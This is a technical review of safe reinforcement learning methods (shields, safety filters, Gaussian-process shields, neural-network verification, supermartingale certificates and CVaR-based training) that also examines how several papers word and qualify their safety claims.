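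For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues implemented masking by shrinking the policy's full action range around its midpoint. In the example, the midpoint is −1 and every value from −5 to −1 is safe, but masking would leave only −1.

One study tested three shielding approaches on an upright pendulum and a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. Each approach used the same set of safe states, five versions of standard learning algorithms and ten training runs per version. No shielded agent violated the constraints, while unshielded agents still violated them after training had converged. On the drone task, the approach that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and intervened least.

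Subtracting a penalty from the reward at each intervention improved the results further. Both replacement and projection then earned more than the average unshielded agent and needed fewer interventions. The guarantee did not depend on the penalty, but the policy learned from it to avoid actions that the shield would block.

No single method does best across the other comparisons. Krasowski and colleagues cite a power systems study in which a fixed backup action worked better than randomly chosen safe actions, and a driving study in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. For training, the survey in *Communications of the ACM* recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield executed. In the drone experiments, this helped when the shield used projection but lowered performance when it used replacement.

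### Shields that allow some risk

An absolute guarantee is often impossible. If other aircraft can behave erratically, a drone may have no action that rules out a collision. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if, according to a probabilistic model, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold ε, assuming the safest possible choices after that action.

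This threshold doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small example, to which we add numbers here. A robot makes four decisions, and its risk of a crash should be at most 10%. Action A is harmless, while action B causes a crash with probability 0.06. The shield allows B at every step, because choosing A from then on would keep the remaining risk at 6%. A policy that always chooses B crashes in 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%, of its runs.

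With an absolute shield, this can't happen, because steps with zero risk add up to zero risk. A probabilistic shield could keep track of the risk already taken and allow B only once. According to the survey, such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they also count past risks that did not lead to harm. A simpler approach divides the permitted risk among the steps. To limit the total to 1% over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow a risk of only 0.001% at each step.

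The survey tested shields with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 and a 20-step lookahead on a drone that the wind had a 5% chance of displacing in each cell. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. The zero-threshold agent took a long detour around the buildings, while the two shields that allowed some risk let the drone fly between the buildings. The agents with those two shields learned faster and collected more reward than both the zero-threshold agent and the unshielded one.

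### What a perfect filter costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not limit an agent's performance, although critics often argue that shielding does. A safety filter does the same job as a shield but works directly on a system with continuous states. It is perfect if it always executes a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action counts as safe if the agent is certain to remain in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

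Their theorem guarantees that the robot never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. It also guarantees that an algorithm proved to converge on ordinary problems of this type still converges with the filter in place. Finally, if the trained policy's return is within some amount of the best return in the filtered problem, it is within the same amount of the best return that any never-failing policy can earn.

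The proof treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the agent has exactly the same choices as in a search limited to policies that never fail.

The theorem's guarantee is relative to policies that never fail. In the third section, a delivery robot could earn 10 on a risky route or 8 on a safe one. If it must never crash, its best return is 8. The theorem guarantees that a perfect filter won't lower this any further, but not that the robot can still earn 10.

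The theorem also requires a perfect filter to exist, every episode to start in the safe set, and the rewards and dynamics to stay the same over time. If disturbances have no upper limit, the safe set may be empty. The cautious braking shield is not perfect, since it assumes a deceleration of 4 and blocks actions that are safe for a vehicle that can achieve 5. The safety guarantee still holds for that vehicle, but the performance guarantee no longer applies.

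Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car from *Safety-Gymnasium*. In one task, the car drove to a fixed goal among four fixed pillars, and in the other, it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Both filters relied on a backup policy trained to avoid collisions. The first used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and allowed the action if the car could stop safely.

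The simulation filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The network filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filters led to returns at least as high as the unfiltered methods did, and the simulation filter had the highest return on the circling task.

These results show that a filter can prevent violations without making learning harder, but they only weakly test the assumptions. The simulation filter predicted the car's movements with the same simulator the car drove in, so an error like the one in the braking example could not occur. The returns don't confirm that the policies were optimal, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks.

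Training the backup policy also took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training on the tasks. The reported violations are only those from task training. A team that had to train the backup policy on a real car might therefore damage the car long before the filter was ready.

### Learning the model from data

If no model is available, the agent can try to learn one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines a learned model with a simple backup controller. The learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger where there is little data.

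Before each step, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took its action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. For each predicted step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe set and the last one lies within a region where the backup controller can keep the system forever. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

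The shield tolerates a small risk at each step, and the total risk is at most the sum. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the tolerance was 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The theorem thus promises an episode without a violation with a probability of at least 90%, on these premises:

- The backup controller keeps the system inside its region under every possible disturbance.
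- The episode starts in that region.
- The Gaussian process's stated uncertainty covers its true error, which may itself fail with a small probability.
- The predicted states are close to normally distributed.

The first premise partly restores the need for a model. For Hopper, Goodall derived the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics. The third premise doesn't hold early in training, when the Gaussian process has little data, and the agents did violate constraints during that period.

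The ellipsoids also appear too small for the stated probability. Goodall sets their size using the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives a radius of 3.7 standard deviations at a tolerance of 0.0001. But Hopper's state has 11 dimensions, and a normally distributed state falls outside an ellipsoid of this radius about 24% of the time. If the ellipsoid lies entirely within a single linear limit, the risk of violating that limit is still at most 0.0001. However, the risks from several limits and up to 100 predicted steps can add up to far more than the tolerance in the theorem.

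In tests after training, the shielded agents were safe in all ten tasks, with five runs per task. On one obstacle course, the shielded agent had an average return of 22.9. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.2 but never stayed safe, while CPO had a return of 15.3 and stayed safe 94% of the time. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the trained policy never controlled the robot. The backup controller alone produced the return of 1,000, which was the bonus for staying upright.

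Using the Gaussian process is faster than simulating random futures. By the counting bound in the previous section, showing with 99% confidence that an action's risk is at most 0.00001 takes about 460,000 simulations without a failure. (Goodall gives 46,000, which is too low by a factor of ten.) A shield would have to repeat these simulations at every step, whereas the Gaussian process needs only one calculation for each predicted step.

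### Verifying a trained policy

Verification proves a property of the trained policy itself, so the policy can run without a shield. The basic technique for a neural network is to take a range of inputs and compute a range that is certain to contain every resulting output.

As an example, consider a tiny network whose input x is a speed reading between 0 and 2. One unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, x − 1), and the braking command is the first minus the second. A negative command would make the vehicle accelerate, so the designer wants to prove that the command is never negative.

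The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove that the difference is never negative. The true range is 0 to 1, but the calculated range is wider because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. If the program splits the inputs at x = 1, it gets a range of 0 to 1 for the lower half and 0 to 2 for the upper half. Neither range contains a negative number, so the proof succeeds.

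Splitting soon takes a lot of computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each input gives 64 pieces for six inputs and about a trillion for 40, the number of sensor readings in Oh and colleagues' circling task. Practical tools therefore split only where it helps and use tighter shapes than simple ranges.

To verify a moving robot's policy, reachability analysis starts from a set of states and uses the policy network to compute a set that contains all possible actions. It then uses a model of the robot's motion to compute a set that contains all possible next states, and so on. If none of these sets of states includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every start for that many steps. If a later set also lies entirely within the starting set, the policy is safe forever.

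Each round adds some states that the robot can't reach, so the sets tend to grow. If they grow to include an unsafe state even though the policy is safe, the program can neither prove nor disprove safety. A proof also applies only to the policy that the program analysed, so further training invalidates it. This is a practical argument for shields, because they only require a proof about the backup controller, which can be much simpler than a neural network.

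When disturbances are random and have no upper limit, almost every state may be reachable, so a worst-case set is of little use. A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of failure instead. It is a function V of the state with three properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

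The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value. If the robot stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, V can't rise on average. If the robot fails with probability p, those failures alone bring the average of V to at least p, so p can't exceed the starting value.

Suppose a robot is n steps from a ledge and each move takes it one step away with probability 0.6 or one step closer with probability 0.4. The function V = (2/3)^n is a certificate because it equals 1 at the ledge and its expected value after one move equals its current value. From ten steps away, the probability of ever falling is therefore at most about 1.7%. This bound holds over unlimited time, whereas adding up a fixed risk limit for each step would eventually give a bound above 100%.

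As with the braking shield, the proof depends on the model. If the robot actually moves closer with probability 0.45, then starting from the same position, it has a 13% chance of ever falling.

A cost critic that predicts the probability of failure estimates the same kind of function as a certificate V. Training makes the critic roughly consistent in the states the robot has visited, but a certificate must satisfy its conditions in every state. Developers can train a neural network as a candidate for V, but a verifier must then check the conditions over the whole state space. A candidate that passes gives a valid bound on the risk even if it is a poor estimate of it.

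### How large a system these methods can handle

The exact methods reach their limits at sizes that are small for a modern robot.

| Method | Practical size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a finite model | Billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Holds for the model |
| Largest safe set of a continuous system (Hamilton–Jacobi analysis) | Four state dimensions according to Krasowski and colleagues, six according to Oh and colleagues | Holds for the model |
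| Gaussian-process shield | Computation becomes demanding above about 20 dimensions, according to Goodall | Probabilistic, under the premises above |
| Filter that trusts a neural network | 40 and 72 sensor readings in the tests by Oh and colleagues | None |

A system with ten measurements, each with ten possible levels, already has ten billion possible states. The computation required by other methods grows more slowly. Krasowski and colleagues note that for set-based reachability analysis, it is usually polynomial in the number of dimensions. However, the sets can't take arbitrary shapes, and one conversion step in their experiments would require too much computation for larger systems.

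The usual reply is that safety may depend on only a few quantities. A drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, and the braking shield needs only distance and speed, even if the policy works from camera images with millions of pixels. The difficulty is then estimating the distance from those images, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that estimate unless the model allows for them. If the robot can't observe its full state, exact computation may be impossible in principle, although cautious shields exist for some of these problems.

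### A tail-risk penalty with a constraint layer

A shield can also be combined with a tail-risk objective. In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) trains an agent to hedge stock-index options, which means trading so that gains on some positions offset losses on others. The cost is the financial loss, and training aims to reduce its CVaR, with the tail share q falling from 0.10 to 0.025 during training.

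A constraint layer then projects each proposed trade onto the nearest one that satisfies a set of rules, including limits on leverage, trade size and how quickly trades may change. For each rule on the state, a function h measures how much room is left. If the leverage limit is 10, for example, h is 10 minus the current leverage. The layer requires the predicted h after the trade to be at least a fixed fraction of its current value, so the portfolio can approach the limit only gradually.

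Zhang proves that h never becomes negative if the layer keeps an extra margin at least as large as the largest possible prediction error, but the paper's optimisation problem omits this margin. Suppose leverage is 9.8, the required fraction is one half, and market movements can add an unpredicted 0.15. Without the margin, the layer allows a predicted leverage of 9.9, so true leverage can reach 10.05, above the limit of 10. With the margin, the layer allows a predicted leverage of at most 9.75, so true leverage stays at or below 9.9.

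The guarantee also requires the optimisation to have a solution that satisfies every rule. If none exists, the layer can allow some rules to be broken at a heavy penalty, and it records the event. Zhang accepts that the guarantee no longer applies in such cases, which were rare in the simulated markets. They can occur with a cap on accumulated losses, for example, because no trade can undo a loss that a sudden price jump has already caused.

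The CVaR objective addresses losses that the rules permit, since a portfolio can stay within every limit on leverage and trade size and still lose heavily in a crash. In the simulated markets, the full method had smaller losses in the worst 1–3% of outcomes than a baseline that used only the constraint layer, while typical results were similar. When Zhang kept the layer but trained for average performance instead of CVaR, the agent still obeyed the rules but had worse tail losses. The paper reports only the direction of that change, so it doesn't show how much protection the CVaR objective added.

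## How do authors state the limits of their safety claims?

Authors in safe reinforcement learning use words such as "worst-case", "hard constraint" and "certificate" for results of very different strength. The table compares prominent wording from eight papers with what their theorems and experiments support.

| Source | Wording | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | "Tail-Risk-Aware" (title), "no safety guarantee" (abstract) | In five tasks, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR |
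| Chemingui and colleagues | "safety certificate" (abstract) | About 99% of late training episodes stayed within budget in four navigation tasks, but the experiments did not enforce the safety theorem's condition |
| Keswani and colleagues | "theoretical guarantees on CVaR estimation error" (abstract) | The bound depends on another error that nobody can measure; average cost was lowest in seven of ten tasks |
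| Wagner and colleagues | "Hard Constraints" (title) | Exact updates reach the lowest possible cost in finite problems; with neural networks, 68% of episodes on PointGoal2 had no cost |
| WCSAC | "Worst-Case" (title) | The method penalises an estimated CVaR, which the original version calculates from a Gaussian |
| *Saute RL* | "Almost Surely Safe" (title) | With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy never exceeds the budget if some policy can avoid doing so |
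| Zhang | "Tail-Safe" (title) | Trades obey the rules if the layer keeps a large enough margin and a solution exists; tail losses have no proved limit |
| Oh and colleagues | "Provably Optimal" (title) | A perfect filter costs no return compared with the best policy that never fails; the tested filters were approximate |

### The same words for different results

In verification, the worst case covers every disturbance the model allows. WCSAC stands for "Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic", but it penalises CVaR, and single outcomes can be far worse than the CVaR. Keswani and colleagues write that their CVaR constraint accounts for "worst-case cost scenarios". Their main experiments use q = 0.5, so "worst-case" there means the average of the worse half of outcomes.

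Wagner and colleagues seek a policy that is safe "almost surely", meaning that with probability one it never incurs a cost. For training, they replace this goal with an average discounted cost of zero. The two are equivalent because costs can't be negative, but only if the average is exactly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that commits one violation at step 500 of every episode has a discounted cost of only 0.007, which looks like zero in most results tables.

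*Saute RL* has the phrase "almost surely safe" in its title, but policies trained with the method can still often exceed the safety budget. Chemingui and colleagues tested it with a budget of 25 in their own comparison. In the last fifth of training, it stayed within budget in over 99% of episodes on the two circling tasks, but in only 56% on PointGoal1 and 58% on CarGoal1. These results don't contradict the paper's theoretical argument, which applies to optimal policies under an infinite penalty. The tested policies were still learning, and a neural network needs a finite penalty.

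"Hard" can describe the task, the training rule or the control of actions. Wagner and colleagues use it for a task in which any violation is unacceptable, and the word "Towards" in their title indicates that they have not fully solved it. Chemingui and colleagues use "hard safety priority" to mean that training ignores reward whenever their risk estimate is too high, but the resulting policy can still exceed its budget. A shield applies the hard rule to every action.

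In verification, a certificate is a function whose conditions a tool has checked over the whole state space. In held-out testing, it is a bound with a stated confidence, calculated from new episodes. SteinGate's certificate is a number that the program recalculates from recent training episodes. Chemingui and colleagues also call the reference distribution behind this number "certified", although no test or proof certifies it and they later explain that it is a specification the user provides.

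They also argue that SteinGate's override for batches with practically no violations "preserves the conservativeness of the Stein certificate". But 16 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 17%, above the 10% risk limit.

In the same abstract, Chemingui and colleagues claim that SteinGate reduces both the frequency and the severity of violations, but the claim about severity is also stronger than their evidence. The method treats all costs above the budget alike because, in their view, "the exact magnitude of the cost becomes secondary" once an episode exceeds it. They report the share of episodes within budget and plot the average cost, which can fall because violations become rarer, even if each one is as bad as before.

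A paper that calls a method "provably safe" should state what the proof covers. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term for hard guarantees both during and after training, and none of the four tail-risk methods in the table meets that standard. The title of Oh and colleagues' paper includes the main premise, "under Safety Filtering", but readers still have to find out that the filter must be perfect and that "optimal" means optimal among policies that never fail.

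The word "safe" can have a narrow meaning. In their main results table, Keswani and colleagues call a method safe on a task if its mean cost is at most 25, although their own method is meant to limit CVaR. On Hopper, their method counts as safe, with a mean cost of 12.5 ± 23.4. If every cost behind that figure were between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not exceed 14, so some of the training runs or test episodes must have had costs above 25. The same is true of PointCircle1, where the cost was 19.2 ± 20.2.

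### Where the limits appear

Hou and colleagues put their main disclaimer in the abstract, where they write that the disagreement penalty is neither the probability of a tail event nor a guaranteed bound on error. They also include a paragraph on statistical scope in the results and a separate limitations section. An appendix table lists six theoretical results, each with its meaning, its main limitation and a way to test it.

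One of those results bounds the share of cost critics whose predictions exceed a reference level. With the paper's settings, this share is at most 24%, which means that at most one of the five critics predicts a cost above that level. This would be true even if all five were badly wrong. The table states that the bound concerns critic outputs and not the costs of episodes, which is useful because someone who saw only the formula could take it for a limit on costly episodes.

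In the body of the paper, Hou and colleagues also warn against attributing every result to the disagreement penalty, a caveat that matters for reading the title and abstract. The multiplier λ scales the penalty together with the ordinary cost term, so the penalty has no effect when λ is zero. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the results there.

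The costs are also synthetic. At each step, the agent incurs a small cost for large actions and a larger one if the size of its observation vector exceeds a threshold. Driving into a hazard zone adds no cost in itself. Hou and colleagues call this a stress test, not a model of physical hazards, but the abstract omits this caveat. A reader who knows the navigation tasks would probably assume that the reported costs measure contact with hazards.

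Their central claim, that no other method had both a higher return and a lower CVaR, is accurate but weak. The same is true of any method with the lowest CVaR on a task, however low its return. It is true of their reproduction of WCSAC on Goal1, which has a return of about zero. Each policy's CVaR at q = 0.05 is also only the highest cost rate in 20 test episodes, and there is a 36% chance that 20 independent episodes include none from the policy's true worst 5%.

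Chemingui and colleagues include no limitations section. They state in the introduction that their safety result needs a trust-region condition and holds "with high probability", and they describe the theorem's condition as sufficient. The experiments did not enforce that condition, but a reader can discover this only by comparing the theorem and the main algorithm listing with the appendix's proof and table of settings.

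Keswani and colleagues also leave their most important limitation to an appendix. Guaranteeing a CVaR limit would require a lower budget than the one they trained with, and they explain there why they didn't use it. The main text presents the corresponding result under the heading "Tail Risk Guarantees". The only drawback they mention in the conclusion is the extra computation. In their impact statement, they recommend the work for autonomous driving and robotics without repeating that every method they tested in a driving simulator stayed above the cost budget.

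The abstract by Wagner and colleagues is the clearest of the four about its theorems. They claim convergence only for an "idealised update" in finite problems, and only local improvements for the version they ran. They omit from the abstract the condition that cost can converge to zero only if some policy has zero cost, but the theorem covers this by referring to the lowest achievable cost. They also state that they aim for a safe policy after training and assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

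### Are disclaimers and idealised theorems enough?

The BCPPO abstract states that the method "provides no safety guarantee", which should prevent the most serious misunderstanding, that it can be deployed as if it had one. But readers may still take "Tail-Risk-Aware" to mean that the penalty responds to rare, high-cost outcomes, when it responds to disagreement among predictions of average cost. Specific limits help more than a general disclaimer. For example, developers who read that the penalty switches off at λ = 0 know to check the value of λ.

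Titles have to be short, and many strong words in them simply name the problem. "Safe reinforcement learning" is the name of the field, so using it in a title isn't much of a safety claim. "Hard Constraints" similarly describes the task. "Certificate" and "guarantee" are closer to safety claims, because they describe something the authors say they have produced.

A theorem can be useful even if no experiment meets its idealised assumptions. Wagner and colleagues use a small example to explain why CPO can be too cautious when the cost budget is zero. The agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one of two actions incurs a cost. CPO's update reduces cost as fast as it can, and in this example it never makes the agent more likely to enter that state. If the agent initially enters it 30% of the time, its return never exceeds 30% of the best safe return.

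An agent can learn the harmless action if each update requires only part of the largest possible cost reduction. Such updates eventually reach the best return available at the lowest cost, according to the convergence theorem. The theorem is a good reason to choose this kind of update, even though it does not cover neural networks. Authors can make this limit clear by listing the theorem's premises and stating which ones their experiment met.

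NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, whether the authors discuss limitations, and whether they give the full assumptions of each theoretical result. NeurIPS also asks authors to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice, and instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

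A checklist of this kind can still miss the gaps described above. Authors can list every assumption of a theorem correctly and then run an algorithm with different settings, or discuss limitations thoroughly in the body of the paper and leave them out of the abstract. For safety claims, it would help to add a short table that lists each premise, whether the experiment met it, and how the authors know.

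### A five-part form for safety claims

A well-stated claim identifies the policy, the quantity, the bound with its confidence, the premises and the evidence for them. The table applies this form to two claims. Chemingui and colleagues make the vague one, that their certificate "provides the agent with a formal guarantee" of staying aligned with the safe reference. Their main safety theorem is the closest precise version. Hou and colleagues make the careful one, concluding that their results support "a non-dominated five-seed mean pair in each task".

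| Part | Vague claim, made precise | Careful claim, written out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy after one training update | Five frozen policies per task, each from a separate training run of one million steps |
| Quantity | Average risk score, roughly the share of episodes over budget | Average return, and the highest cost rate in 20 test episodes, averaged over the five policies |
| Bound and confidence | At most 0.10, with probability at least 1 − 2δ | No bound; none of six other methods had better averages for both quantities |
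| Premises | Exact values for current risk and advantages, a large enough λ, and an update that satisfies the tightened constraint | Synthetic costs, the chosen cost limits, and other methods that were not retuned |
| Evidence | None for the values of risk and advantages; λ was fixed in advance, and the printed algorithms omit the tightened constraint | 175 training runs; 95% intervals favoured the method on both quantities in 3 of 30 comparisons |

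Written this way, the vague claim applies to a single update, under assumptions that the experiments did not establish. The careful claim changes less, but it is now clearly a comparison of averages and contains no limit on cost.

The form also helps developers decide which test to run. Suppose they freeze one SteinGate policy and run it on 2,000 new PointGoal1 episodes, of which 26 exceed the cost budget of 25, about the same rate as late in training. They could write: "This policy exceeds a cost of 25 in at most 1.8% of episodes, with 95% confidence, if episodes are independent draws from the simulator's standard layouts. We fixed the number of episodes in advance and generated a new layout for each one." This claim covers only one policy in one simulator and does not limit how far an episode can exceed the budget. But it is much stronger than the theorem's limit of 0.10, and the developers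 can check its premises.
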